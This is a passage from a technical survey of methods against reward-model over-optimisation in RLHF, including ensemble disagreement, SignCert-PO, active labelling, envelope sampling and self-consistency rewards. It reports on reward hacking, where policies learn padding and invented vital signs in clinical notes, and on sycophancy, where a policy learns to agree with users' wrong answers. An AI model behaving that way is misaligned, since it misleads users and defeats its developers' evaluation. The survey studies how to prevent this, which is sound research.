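The policy had 7 billion parameters, and a reward model with 13 billion provided the gold reward. Several of the comparison methods also received GPT-4 grades, for a random 25% of the responses:

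| Method | Helpful, 2B proxy | Harmless, 2B proxy | Helpful, 7B proxy | Harmless, 7B proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| PPO, random 25% graded | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Retrained adapters, random 25% graded | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| UGDA | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

Before optimisation the policy scored 0.62 for helpfulness and 0.58 for harmlessness. With the same number of grades, selected responses led to considerably higher gold reward than random ones. In a separate evaluation, GPT-4 preferred UGDA's policy to the retrained-adapter baseline in 49% to 55% of comparisons and preferred the baseline in 22% to 33%, depending on a setting of the influence calculation. GPT-4 had also supplied the grades, so it was not an independent judge.

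Removing either selection step made the results worse, so disagreement alone does not explain the whole gain. Part of the gain may also come from how UGDA was evaluated, because Sun and colleagues calculated influence with preferred responses from the HH-RLHF test sets and evaluated on helpful and harmless test data from the same source. On RewardBench, UGDA's reward model beat the alternatives in every category except reasoning, perhaps because the selected responses included few reasoning tasks.

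Three adapters give a very rough measure of disagreement. If their rewards are normally distributed and one response has twice the true variance of another, the measured variances come out in the wrong order a third of the time. Responses that all three adapters overrate by the same amount have no variance, so step 3 tends to exclude them before GPT-4 can grade them.

In a small DPO pilot, Afrin and Shihab tested selection by disagreement without outside grades. Both arms started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and ran for three rounds. In each round, the current policy wrote at least two responses to every prompt, and several judges scored them on a common scale. One arm trained on the prompts with the highest average disagreement, the other on a random sample of the same size. In both arms, the judges' mean score determined the preferred response, and the researchers discarded near-ties.

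The repeat experiment used three random seeds, and a judge that had not supplied labels scored the policies on 120 held-out prompts. The disagreement arm scored higher with every seed, by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002, an average of 0.023 (95% confidence interval −0.023 to 0.069, two-sided p = 0.25). The difference is not statistically significant, but this does not show that the two arms are equivalent.

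With three seeds, the pilot could not have produced a significant result. Its test compares the observed differences with all eight combinations of their signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/8, or 0.25. Getting below 0.05 would take at least six seeds, all favouring the same arm. Afrin and Shihab also planned control arms that matched the selected prompts for length, initial reward and size of update, but did not run them. These controls matter because prompts with high disagreement may be longer or harder than average.

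The labels also came from the judges' own mean score, so this design could not correct any error they shared.

### Reweighting updates that could reverse

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) replaces the ensemble with a set of hypothetical reward models, all close to the one in use. Its method, SignCert-PO, reweights the policy's own responses during reinforcement learning and doesn't change the labelled data.

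SignCert-PO builds on a version of GRPO in which a response's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of its group. If the reward model gets the sign of the advantage wrong, training reinforces a bad response or suppresses a good one. SignCert-PO measures how easily the sign could change.

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the response's hidden state h, with weights w. If h̄ is the group's average hidden state, the advantage is w · (h − h̄). Changing the weights by a vector of length at most ε can change the advantage by at most ε‖h − h̄‖, where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The smallest change that could bring the advantage to zero therefore has length

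Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖.

SignCert-PO replaces each advantage A with its worst-case value within ε, which is A · (1 − ε/Δ). For example, two responses might both have an advantage of 1, with hidden states at distances of 2 and 10 from the group average. Their values of Δ are 0.5 and 0.1. With ε = 0.2, the first keeps 60% of its advantage, while the second gets a weight of −1, so training makes it less likely even though the reward model scored it above average.

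Negative weights are a deliberate part of the method. The researchers choose ε so that a set fraction of each batch has a Δ below ε. In one experiment that fraction was 40%, so training pushed 40% of the responses against the direction the reward model indicated.

They tested the method with gold models on summaries of Reddit posts and on instructions from AlpacaFarm. The figures are win rates against human-written references for summaries and the benchmark's reference responses for instructions, as judged by the gold model:

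| Task and policy | Before training | Ordinary GRPO variant | Ensemble of three | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 58.1% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
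| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO did best in five of the six settings. In the sixth, a method that penalises unfamiliar responses did best, at 78.3%. The ensemble applied a variance penalty and used smaller reward models to keep its total size comparable, which may partly explain its poor results. Some of SignCert-PO's larger gains came with the smallest models, and its advantage over ordinary training on summaries with Qwen2.5 3B was only 1.3 points. Ono and colleagues also chose every method's hyperparameters by its gold win rate, which a developer without a gold model could not do.

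This experiment tracked gold reward against KL divergence, unlike most experiments on data selection. With Pythia 1B, ordinary training reached its highest gold reward at about 100 nats and then got worse. SignCert-PO ended with a higher gold reward, so stopping ordinary training at its peak would not have matched it. The proxy's accuracy on the policy's own responses fell towards 50% under ordinary training but stayed around 60% with SignCert-PO. SignCert-PO added almost no training time. It still needed a KL penalty, because gold reward collapsed under both methods when the penalty coefficient was only 0.001.

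The formula covers changes only to the reward model's final layer. In a separate test, the researchers perturbed all of the model's parameters and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between Δ and how often the advantage kept its sign. For responses with a larger Δ, the advantage was also more likely to have the same sign under the gold model.

The reward model can be seriously wrong about a response with a large Δ. Since A is the product of w and h − h̄, Δ equals the length of w times the absolute cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is large when a response differs from its group mainly in features that the reward model weights heavily. If padding is one of those features, every nearby reward model will also reward padding, and SignCert-PO will barely reduce that reward.

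## When should doubtful examples be sent for new labels?

If the existing labels and the reward model share an error, reweighting those labels will not correct it, and a new label is needed from someone who does not make the same mistake. So although uncertain examples are unreliable for training, they may be the best ones to send for new labels, because those labels could change the model.

Suppose that one member of an ensemble predicts the right probabilities, but nobody knows which. A new label is useful to the extent that it reduces the uncertainty about which member is right. On average, this reduction is exactly the disagreement term in the entropy formula. If half the members give a response a 95% chance of winning and the other half give it 5%, a label reduces the uncertainty by 0.49 nats on average. If every member gives it 50%, a label doesn't reduce the uncertainty at all, because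 neither label would be evidence for one member over another.

This measure also gives a label no value when every ensemble member gives the response 95%, even though a label showing that they were all wrong would be very useful. Afrin and Shihab proved that disagreement cannot reveal errors that all the members share, so a developer who labels only the pairs on which the ensemble disagrees will tend to miss those errors.

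### Disagreement compared with random choice

Ensemble disagreement can also fail at choosing which examples to label, a task it should suit. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) built an ensemble from one language model with 417 million parameters, giving each member a new random output layer. For each of 4,096 labels, they drew 16 comparisons at random from a pool of about 93,000 human comparisons of summaries and revealed the label of the one that looked most informative. Each member trained on a random half of the comparisons selected this way.

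Over five training runs, none of three methods for choosing examples to label produced a significantly more accurate reward model than random choice. The methods selected examples where the ensemble's averaged prediction was closest to 50%, where its members' predictions had the highest variance, or where one randomly chosen member gave the highest reward.

Predictions close to 50% often come from pairs of responses that are about equally good. Selecting pairs by the variance between ensemble members should avoid these near-ties, so Gleave and Irving tested whether that variance tracked error. They trained a reward model on the full dataset, treated its probabilities as correct and drew new labels from them. The rank correlation between an ensemble's variance and its error was at most 0.36. At that correlation, if both were normally distributed, the highest-variance pair out of 16 would have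 an error only about 0.6 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.8 if variance tracked error perfectly.

Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues later found that reward models from different pretraining runs vary more, which is consistent with this suspicion, but they did not test active labelling. Gleave and Irving also point out that their pool contained only existing pairs of summaries, and that newly generated pairs might be more informative.

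### Choosing which responses to compare

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) gives the selection rule far more pairs to choose from. For every prompt, 30 open-weight models each write a response, which makes 435 possible pairs. An ensemble of small networks on top of one fixed language model predicts each response's reward r and the spread u of that prediction. The rule then selects one pair per prompt, a large language model judges it, and the ensemble is retrained after each batch.

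If each reward lies within c·u of its estimate, the probability that response a beats response b lies between

σ(r_a − r_b − c(u_a + u_b)) and σ(r_a − r_b + c(u_a + u_b)).

The selection rules use these limits, or random draws from the range of plausible rewards, in different ways:

- **InfoMax** takes the pair with the widest range.
- **Double Thompson sampling (DTS)** makes two random draws of the rewards and takes the best response in each.
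- **MaxMinLCB** takes the response with the best worst-case chance against its toughest rival, together with that rival.
- **Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS)** takes the best response in one draw and the worst in another.
- **DeltaUCB** takes the pair with the highest upper limit.

For example, suppose A and B have predicted rewards of 3 and 0, each with a spread of 0.2, and C and D both have predicted rewards of 1, each with a spread of 1. With c = 1, A has a 93% to 97% chance of beating B, while C has a 12% to 88% chance of beating D. InfoMax selects C and D, and DeltaUCB selects A and B.

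The baselines were random pairs, the best and worst of all 30 responses according to the judge (MaxMin), and the original UltraFeedback recipe, which scores four responses and pairs the best with one of the others. A further baseline, DeltaQwen, pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model and assumes that the larger model's is better. Melikidze and colleagues used each dataset to train a policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table gives gains in percentage points over the starting model:

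| Selection rule | Responses judged per prompt | Policy, average of four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaQwen | 0 | +13.7 | +10.0 |
| DRTS | 2 | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| MaxMin | 30 | +11.1 | +31.8 |
| Random | 2 | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| UltraFeedback recipe | 4 | +3.6 | +28.7 |
| DTS | 2 | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| InfoMax | 2 | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | +1.6 | +23.0 |

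InfoMax, which selects purely for uncertainty, produced worse policies than random choice. Its reward models scored 1.9 points higher, just below the 2-point difference that the researchers treat as meaningful. DTS and MaxMinLCB tended to compare two strong answers, which left little contrast to learn from.

Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by the better rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, outperformed policies trained on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models improved more gradually and needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match those trained on the full dataset without active selection. The rules reduced only the number of labels needed. Every prompt still needed 30 responses, and for the experiments the judge had scored all of them in advance.

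Much of the benefit for policies seems to come from pairs with a large quality gap rather than from labelling uncertain cases. In the example, the ensemble gives A a 95% chance of beating B, so the label will usually confirm its prediction. DeltaQwen uses no labels, yet it produced the best DPO policy. It did much worse for reward models and with two alternatives to DPO, which the researchers attribute to its lack of variety.

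Selecting for large gaps is less risky when pairs are sent for new labels than when filtering pairs that are already labelled. If the ensemble overrates a flawed response, DeltaUCB may select it, but the judge can still reject it. Melikidze and colleagues measured benchmark scores after training, so their results do not show whether the selected labels delayed over-optimisation.

### Asking a stronger judge only when necessary

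A developer can also request a judgement during policy optimisation and use it immediately. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, combined a fast preference model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, with DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before giving a verdict. The preference model reads two responses together and predicts the reward gap between them. It also calculates

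u = √(1 + λ · φᵀΣφ),

where φ is a list of features of the pair, λ is a constant, and Σ is small in directions that the training pairs covered well. Like the Bayesian last layer, u is therefore high for unfamiliar comparisons. If it exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek-R1 decides the comparison.

Sending the pairs with the smallest predicted gaps would be simpler, but many of those are near-ties that a stronger judge cannot settle either. Xu and colleagues therefore route by u and compare the results with sending the same number of random pairs:

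| Benchmark | Share sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RewardBench | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
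| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| RM-Bench | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Sending 42.5% of the RewardBench pairs to DeepSeek-R1 gave 86% of the improvement from sending them all. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge can look past differences in style, sending 44.1% gave 69% of the improvement. Uncertain pairs took DeepSeek-R1 longer to judge, but choosing pairs by uncertainty still did better than choosing them at random for the same running time. On RewardBench, judging the 24.1% most uncertain pairs took 540 seconds, about as long as judging a random 42.5%, and gave 1.5 points higher accuracy.

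The effect on trained policies was smaller. Xu and colleagues trained the policies with a method related to GRPO, using four responses per prompt. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, the policy's win rate was 28.1% without the judge, 29.8% when the most uncertain 18.3% of comparisons were sent to the judge, and 28.5% when a similar number were chosen at random. On MT-Bench, the best run with random routing matched the best run with uncertainty routing.

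The verdicts affected only the current policy update. The preference model did not train on them, so similar errors would have to be sent for a verdict again. Mistakes it had learned from its training pairs, such as a preference for padding, would never be sent, because those examples would resemble its training data. The researchers did not track gold reward, so the effect on over-optimisation is unknown.

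### Conflicts between the policy and the proxy

The policy itself can supply a warning when all the reward models agree. If a proxy gives a high reward to a response that the policy considers very unlikely, optimisation will push the policy towards text it would not normally write. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, look for such cases. For each prompt, the policy writes N responses, and each response y gets a conflict score:

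conflict(y) = | (r(y) − mean r)/sd(r) − (log π(y) − mean log π)/sd(log π) |,

where the means and standard deviations cover the N responses. A response with a reward two standard deviations above average and a log-probability one below has a score of 3.

The method also measures how closely the policy and the proxy agree in ranking the responses. It takes the number of pairs they order the same way, subtracts the number they order differently, and divides by the total number of pairs. People label the prompts with low ranking agreement and a high average conflict score, starting with the most severe conflicts if the budget is limited. The developer then retrains the proxy and the policy, and can repeat the process.

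Conflict between the proxy reward model and the policy does not show which is wrong. The proxy's rewards may be improving the policy, or both models may lack the relevant knowledge. In one example, the proxy gave a high reward to advice on secretly disposing of toxic chemicals, a kind of harm missing from both models' training data.

The experiments used a policy with 6.9 billion parameters and a proxy with 1 billion, each trained on only part of the relevant data. Larger reward models supplied the new labels and also graded the results. Raising the conflict threshold selects fewer responses, and each random sample matched the selected set in size:

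| Labels used to refine the proxy | Harm score (lower is safer) | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.92 | −2.32 |
| Random, size matched to low threshold | 2.27 | 0.22 |
| Random, size matched to high threshold | −0.64 | 1.03 |
| Conflict, low threshold | 1.59 | 2.33 |
| Conflict, high threshold | −2.90 | 3.36 |

Selecting examples by conflict gave better results than selecting the same number at random, and results were similar with GPT-4o's labels. Liu and colleagues conclude that more extreme conflicts are more valuable, because a higher threshold gave better results with fewer labels. But smaller random samples also did better than larger ones, so part of that improvement must come from something other than the severity of the conflicts.

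The high threshold for the safety task was an average conflict score of 1.6. If ρ is the correlation between reward and log-probability, the average score cannot exceed √(2 − 2ρ), so a prompt can reach 1.6 only if ρ is −0.28 or lower. The method therefore selects prompts for which the proxy tends to give higher rewards to responses that are less likely under the policy. Since long texts have low total probabilities, a proxy that rewards length would produce many such conflicts. Selecting these prompts could expose padding, but it could also flag answers that are long for good reason.

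The responses come from the policy before it has optimised against the proxy. If 1% of its responses are flawed, a set of eight contains a flawed one only 8% of the time.

### Retraining on the current policy's outputs

Optimisation makes rare flawed responses common, so a developer can find them by labelling what the optimised policy writes. In each round of iterated RLHF, the latest policy generates new pairs of responses, people label them, and the developer trains a new reward model and optimises again.

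In the three-response example, only 2% of random pairs from the reference model compare the flawed response with a better one. At a KL penalty of L = 1, the flawed response makes up 23% of the optimised policy's output, and 35% of pairs make this comparison. At L = 0.5, the flawed response makes up 88% of the output, so most pairs contain it twice and only 21% compare it with a better one. A heavily over-optimised policy can therefore generate fewer informative pairs than one that has only begun to over-optimise.

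In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with a gold model of 7 billion parameters, a policy of 410 million and proxies of 70 and 160 million. In every round, the gold model labelled pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions. Over-optimisation tended to shrink from round to round, and gold reward rose. The improvement slowed after about three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth in every variant tested.

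Training each new proxy reward model on the labels from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest labels or a fixed-size sample. Restarting each round from the initial policy was the most robust choice, though it limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation, even with a better reward model.

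The slowing gains fit Gao and colleagues' formula, in which the benefit of relabelling grows with the logarithm of the number of stages. By that formula, the second stage adds 0.69·b·d, the third 0.41·b·d and the fourth 0.29·b·d. However, pooling also gave the fourth proxy four times as many labels as the first. Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, so some of the improvement Wolf and colleagues observed may have come from the amount of data rather than its source.

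### Sampling where optimisation could lead

Each round of iterated RLHF requires new labels and another training run. Dandapanthula and colleagues developed envelope sampling to choose a small number of responses for experts to label before one final optimisation. It selects responses based on how optimisation might change the policy, and it doesn't require an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty.

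Let h be the true reward, r the proxy after the new labels have corrected it, and ρ the distribution from which the developer draws responses to label. The regret is how much worse the policy optimised for r does than the policy optimised for h, measured by true reward minus the KL penalty. The researchers proved that

regret ≤ (1/2L) · C · Var_ρ(h − r),

where L is the penalty coefficient. The variance measures the error left in the corrected proxy on responses like those labelled. The coverage factor C is the largest ratio between a response's probability under an optimised policy and its probability under ρ, considering every policy optimised for a mixture of r and h. A small remaining error therefore gives little protection if the policy can move to responses that ρ rarely produces.

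The proof starts from the fact that the regret equals L times the KL divergence from the policy for r to the policy for h. Changing the reward gradually from r to h gives a path of policies, and the divergence is a weighted sum of the variances of h − r under these policies. No response is more than C times as likely under any of them as under ρ, so each variance is at most C times the variance under ρ.

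Since nobody knows h in advance, the method assumes that both h and r are close to the current proxy. It assumes that each one's difference from the proxy has a variance of at most M² over the outputs of the policy optimised for that proxy, and a range of at most S. For each response, the researchers find the highest probability that any policy optimised for a reward within these limits could give it. Rescaling these probabilities to sum to one gives the envelope, which minimises the worst-case C.

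Suppose there were only two possible policies. One writes response A 90% of the time and response B 10% of the time, and the other does the reverse. The envelope gives each response a probability of 50%, so neither policy makes either response more than 1.8 times as likely as the envelope does. Labelling only the first policy's outputs would leave B nine times as likely under the second policy as in the labelled data.

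If p is a response's probability under the policy optimised for the current proxy, its highest possible probability is

p / [p + (1 − p) · e^(−s/L)], where s is the smaller of M/√(p(1 − p)) and S.

Dividing this by p gives a weight w, which is larger for rarer responses. The procedure is then:

1. Optimise a policy against the current proxy.
2. Draw a response from it and calculate p and w.
3. Keep the response with probability w · e^(−S/L), and repeat until there are enough.
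4. Have an expert label the kept responses, and correct the proxy.
5. Optimise the initial policy against the corrected proxy.

In the three-response example at L = 0.5, M = 2.5 and S = 5 are large enough to allow for the proxy's error, and the envelope then gives each response a probability of about one third. But step 3 would keep fewer than one draw in 7,000. When rejection discards this many draws, the developer can instead train a policy on the proxy reward plus a bonus of L · log w. The envelope is the exact solution to this training objective.

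### One hundred rare errors

Dandapanthula and colleagues calculated how many labels the method needs in a simplified case with one good output, whose true reward is 0, and K bad outputs, whose true reward is −1. The proxy scores the good output correctly but gives every bad one the same positive reward. The initial policy produces the bad outputs with a total probability of ε, divided equally among them. Labelling an output corrects only that output's score.

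The calculation assumes ideal optimisation with a weak enough KL penalty that bad outputs make up at least half of the output after training on the uncorrected proxy. It also requires that the smaller of 2M and S be at least L · log(2K). Each bad output then has a probability of at least 1/(2(K + 1)) under the envelope. With a failure chance of δ, all of them receive a label after

2(K + 1) · log(K/δ)

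draws. For K = 100 and δ = 5%, this is 202 × log 2,000, or about 1,540.

If the labels go to the initial policy's ordinary outputs, the theorem guarantees failure, with probability at least 1 − δ, for any number of labels up to

(K/2ε) · log[K/(8 · log(1/δ))].

With ε = 1%, this comes to about 7,100. At that point, on average, 49 of the 100 bad outputs still have no label. The theorem guarantees with 95% probability that at least 12 remain unlabelled, which is enough for bad outputs to make up at least 10% of the final policy's output. Labelling all 100, with a 5% chance of missing any, would take about 76,000 ordinary labels.

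The task may be much easier in practice than it would be if each label corrected only one output. An expert who sees one invented blood pressure reading can add a rule against all such readings.

### Clinical notes and agreement with users

The clinical experiment relied on this kind of generalisation. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote notes from transcripts of medical appointments, and an 8-billion-parameter judge scored their completeness. The judge rewarded notes for including vital signs, even invented ones. In one transcript, the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal. The note listed a blood pressure of 120/80 and four other measurements, and the judge gave it full marks.

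GPT-5.6 Terra stood in for a physician and graded eight notes, which another model used to rewrite the judge's rubric. The notes came either from the initial policy or from the envelope. The researchers then trained the policy with DPO against each revised judge, three times, and GPT-5.6 Terra graded the results:

| DPO updates | Quality, initial-policy notes | Quality, envelope notes | Three or more invented values, initial-policy notes | Three or more invented values, envelope notes |
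|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.651 | 0.651 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 32 | 0.663 | 0.659 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 64 | 0.589 | 0.666 | 15.1% | 2.1% |
| 128 | 0.563 | 0.658 | 19.8% | 1.0% |

With labels on the initial policy's notes, quality rose slightly and then fell while the original judge's completeness score kept rising, which is over-optimisation. With envelope labels, quality showed no clear decline over the same number of updates. At 128 updates, quality was 0.095 higher with envelope labels (95% interval 0.049 to 0.150). It was barely better than the untrained model's, so the main benefit of envelope labels was avoiding harm. The reference grader was a language model, so these results would not show an error it shared with the judge.

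In the sycophancy experiment, the user suggested a wrong answer to each of 58 trivia questions. The policy could choose only between that answer and the correct one, and a judge rewarded agreement with the user. Before optimisation, the policy was wrong 3.1% of the time. Ideal optimisation against the judge, calculated exactly at L = 0.25, raised this to 37.7%. The error rate was still above 33% after 256 labels drawn from the initial policy, but was 2.1% after 256 envelope labels.

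Collecting a label for all 116 possible answers took about 450 draws when sampling from the envelope, compared with more than 14,000 when sampling from the initial policy. A developer with so few possible answers would label each one once, so the experiment mainly tests the theory.

In both experiments, it also worked well to label samples from the policy optimised against the original judge, as in one round of iterated RLHF. After 64 updates on the clinical task, 1 of 192 notes had three or more invented values with these labels, compared with 4 with envelope labels and 29 with labels on the initial policy's notes. The difference in quality between the first two was too small to distinguish from chance.

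In a simulation with four bad outputs that the proxy overrated by different amounts, labelling outputs from the envelope worked clearly better than labelling outputs from the optimised policy. The optimised policy concentrated on the most overrated output, so labelling its outputs corrected that error but not the other three. With 64 labels, regret stayed above 3.4 when the labelled outputs came from the optimised policy and fell below 0.2 when they came from the envelope.

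## Can a model choose training data by its own confidence?

A developer can train a policy on the answers it is already most sure of, without expert labels, stronger judges or reward models, which all add information the policy lacks. On mathematics problems, this can work almost as well as training on correct answers. In longer runs it often ruins the policy, because the policy can get a perfect score for consistency by giving every question the same answer.

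### Signals of confidence

Researchers have tried four main signals:

- **Majority vote.** The policy answers a question several times, and the most common final answer becomes the label. The fraction of samples that give this answer is its vote share.
- **Token probability and entropy.** Confidence can be the product of the probabilities that the policy gave to the tokens it wrote, or their average logarithm. Other versions use the whole distribution over the next token, either through its entropy, which is low when few tokens are plausible, or through self-certainty, which measures how far the distribution is from uniform.
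- **Stated confidence.** The policy writes a number after its answer, such as 8 out of 10.
- **Consistency between versions.** The current policy and its predecessor rank the same responses, and the developer measures how well the two rankings agree.

Voting relies on correct solutions reaching the same answer and incorrect ones reaching different answers. In *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024) found a correlation of 0.8 between vote share and accuracy on their reasoning datasets. But samples from one policy have even more in common than the members of an ensemble, so a mistake the policy makes consistently also wins the vote.

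### Preference pairs from vote counts

Prasad and colleagues turn votes into training data for DPO:

1. Sample eight solutions to each problem and count the votes for each final answer.
2. Drop the problem if the most common answer has less than half the votes.
3. Choose a solution with the most common answer as the preferred response and one with the least common answer as the rejected response.
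4. Train with the DPO loss plus a term that raises the preferred solution's probability. Multiply both by the difference in votes divided by eight.
5. Repeat with the new model and a stricter threshold, adding problems that a language model has written.

If five solutions give 12, two give 15 and one gives 20, the pair sets 12 against 20 and has a weight of (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5. After two rounds with Llama-3 8B, the accuracy of a single answer on school problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH) was:

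| Source of the preference labels | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.2% | 14.5% |
| Separate reward model | 50.1% | 18.1% |
| Vote counts | 63.9% | 19.7% |
| Correct answers | 64.3% | 20.3% |

On GSM8K, the trained model's single answers were more accurate than the original model's vote over eight samples, which was right 51.8% of the time, so training did more than copy the original votes. Vote accuracy stopped improving after the first round, going from 71.5% to 71.1% on GSM8K and from 25.7% to 24.6% on MATH. Later rounds therefore had no better labels to learn from, and a third round added little.

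The vote threshold works like a reward-gap filter, trading the number of pairs against their quality. On MATH, after one round:

| Minimum vote share | Pairs | Accuracy of preferred minus rejected responses | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6,700 | 18 points | 15.4% |
| 30% | 2,400 | 44 points | 16.3% |
| 50% | 1,800 | 57 points | 17.4% |
| 70% | 700 | 68 points | 14.8% |

The strictest threshold gave the cleanest pairs but the worst model, probably because it left so few pairs. Prasad and colleagues chose the threshold and the stopping point using about 800 problems with known answers from each dataset, so the method still relied on some outside labels.

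### Consistency between versions

In self-rewarding training, one model writes several responses, ranks them itself and then trains on its own ranking. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, argue that this forces a model to choose between responses of similar quality and then treat the choice as certain. Their method softens the labels according to how much the ranking changed since the previous round:

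1. Sample five responses to each prompt.
2. Rank them by the current model's implicit reward, with the initial model as the reference.
3. Rank them again using the previous version of the model.
4. Compute C, the share of response pairs that both versions put in the same order, averaged over all prompts.
5. Train on the best and worst responses with the loss C · (DPO loss) + (1 − C) · (DPO loss with the label reversed).

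C is the fraction of response pairs on which the versions agree. Five responses make ten pairs, so if the versions agree on eight, C is 0.8. The method is label smoothing with α = 1 − C, so the best reward gap rises from about 1.0 at C = 0.73 to about 2.4 at C = 0.92.

Average accuracy on five question-answering and mathematics tasks was:

| Stage | Llama-3, plain self-rewarding | Llama-3, CREAM | Llama-2, plain self-rewarding | Llama-2, CREAM |
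|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-rewarding | 80.2% | 80.2% | 49.4% | 49.4% |
| First round | 81.0% | 81.7% | 48.0% | 48.8% |
| Second round | 80.7% | 83.4% | 40.1% | 50.5% |

CREAM prevented the severe decline in Llama-2, but measuring consistency contributed little, since a hand-tuned fixed value of C reached 50.0%. With Llama-3, the fixed value reached only 81.3%, so measuring consistency mattered more. C is an average over all prompts, so it softens every label equally, whether or not the label is doubtful.

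Consistency is also weak evidence of accuracy. By the second round, successive versions of Llama-3 trained with CREAM agreed on 92% of pairs, yet Wang, He and colleagues found that the model ranked no more than about 70% of test pairs correctly. The versions therefore probably agreed on many wrong rankings.

### Rewarding the majority answer

TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a vote among the model's own answers as the reward. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The policy generates several responses to an unlabelled problem, and a program finds the most common final answer. Responses with that answer get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. After one policy-gradient update, the new policy generates new responses for another vote. The problems can be the test questions,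 since the method never uses their reference answers.

Suppose a policy gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. A vote over 15 samples selects the first answer about 79% of the time, and a vote over 63 samples about 95%. If each update reached the ideal policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β, it would multiply the majority answer's odds by e^(1/β). With β = 1, and assuming that the first answer wins every vote:

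| Updates | Share of the first answer | Accuracy if it is right | Accuracy if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 92% | 92% | 8% |
| 3 | 97% | 97% | 3% |

The reward rises identically whether the answer that first wins the vote is right or wrong. If it is wrong, the correct answer soon becomes too rare to win a vote, and training entrenches the error. This takes longer in practice because real updates move only part of the way towards the ideal policy.

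He et al. state a theorem that the probability of the initial majority answer converges to 1 at a geometric rate, as long as the majority answer never changes. They assume only that each update raises this probability, which doesn't guarantee convergence to 1 because a rising probability could level off at 70%. The convergence does follow if every update reaches the ideal policy. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) similarly argues that the reward drives the probability of the most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

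Experiments on single problems are mostly consistent with this. He et al. trained a small Qwen3 model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding it for low entropy. The model's most likely answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training did not change whether it was correct.

### Why wrong votes can still help

Training on many problems at once can do better than the 60/40 example suggests. TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority vote over 64 samples on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%. If each problem's vote affected only that problem, wrong majorities would have stayed wrong.

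Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, attribute the improvement to the problems sharing the model's parameters. In a typical batch, a problem's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, and the rest comes from the other problems. Wrong votes do little harm if they push the parameters in unrelated directions. In the first training batch of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer. According to a linear approximation, the update based on votes still raised the expected accuracy on 82% of them.

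Random errors only make the update smaller. If a reward r of 0 or 1 flips with probability ε, its expected value is ε + (1 − 2ε)r. Subtracting the group average removes the constant, which leaves the correct update multiplied by 1 − 2ε. Errors with a common cause change the direction as well. Wilson and colleagues compared updates from different rewards with the update from correct answers, using a cosine that is 1 for the same direction and negative for opposing ones:

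| Reward | Share of rewards that are wrong | Cosine with the correct update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Correct rewards with random flips | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Correct rewards with flips based on length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Correct rewards with flips based on length | 31.4% | −0.13 |

The value of 1.01 reflects sampling error in the estimate.

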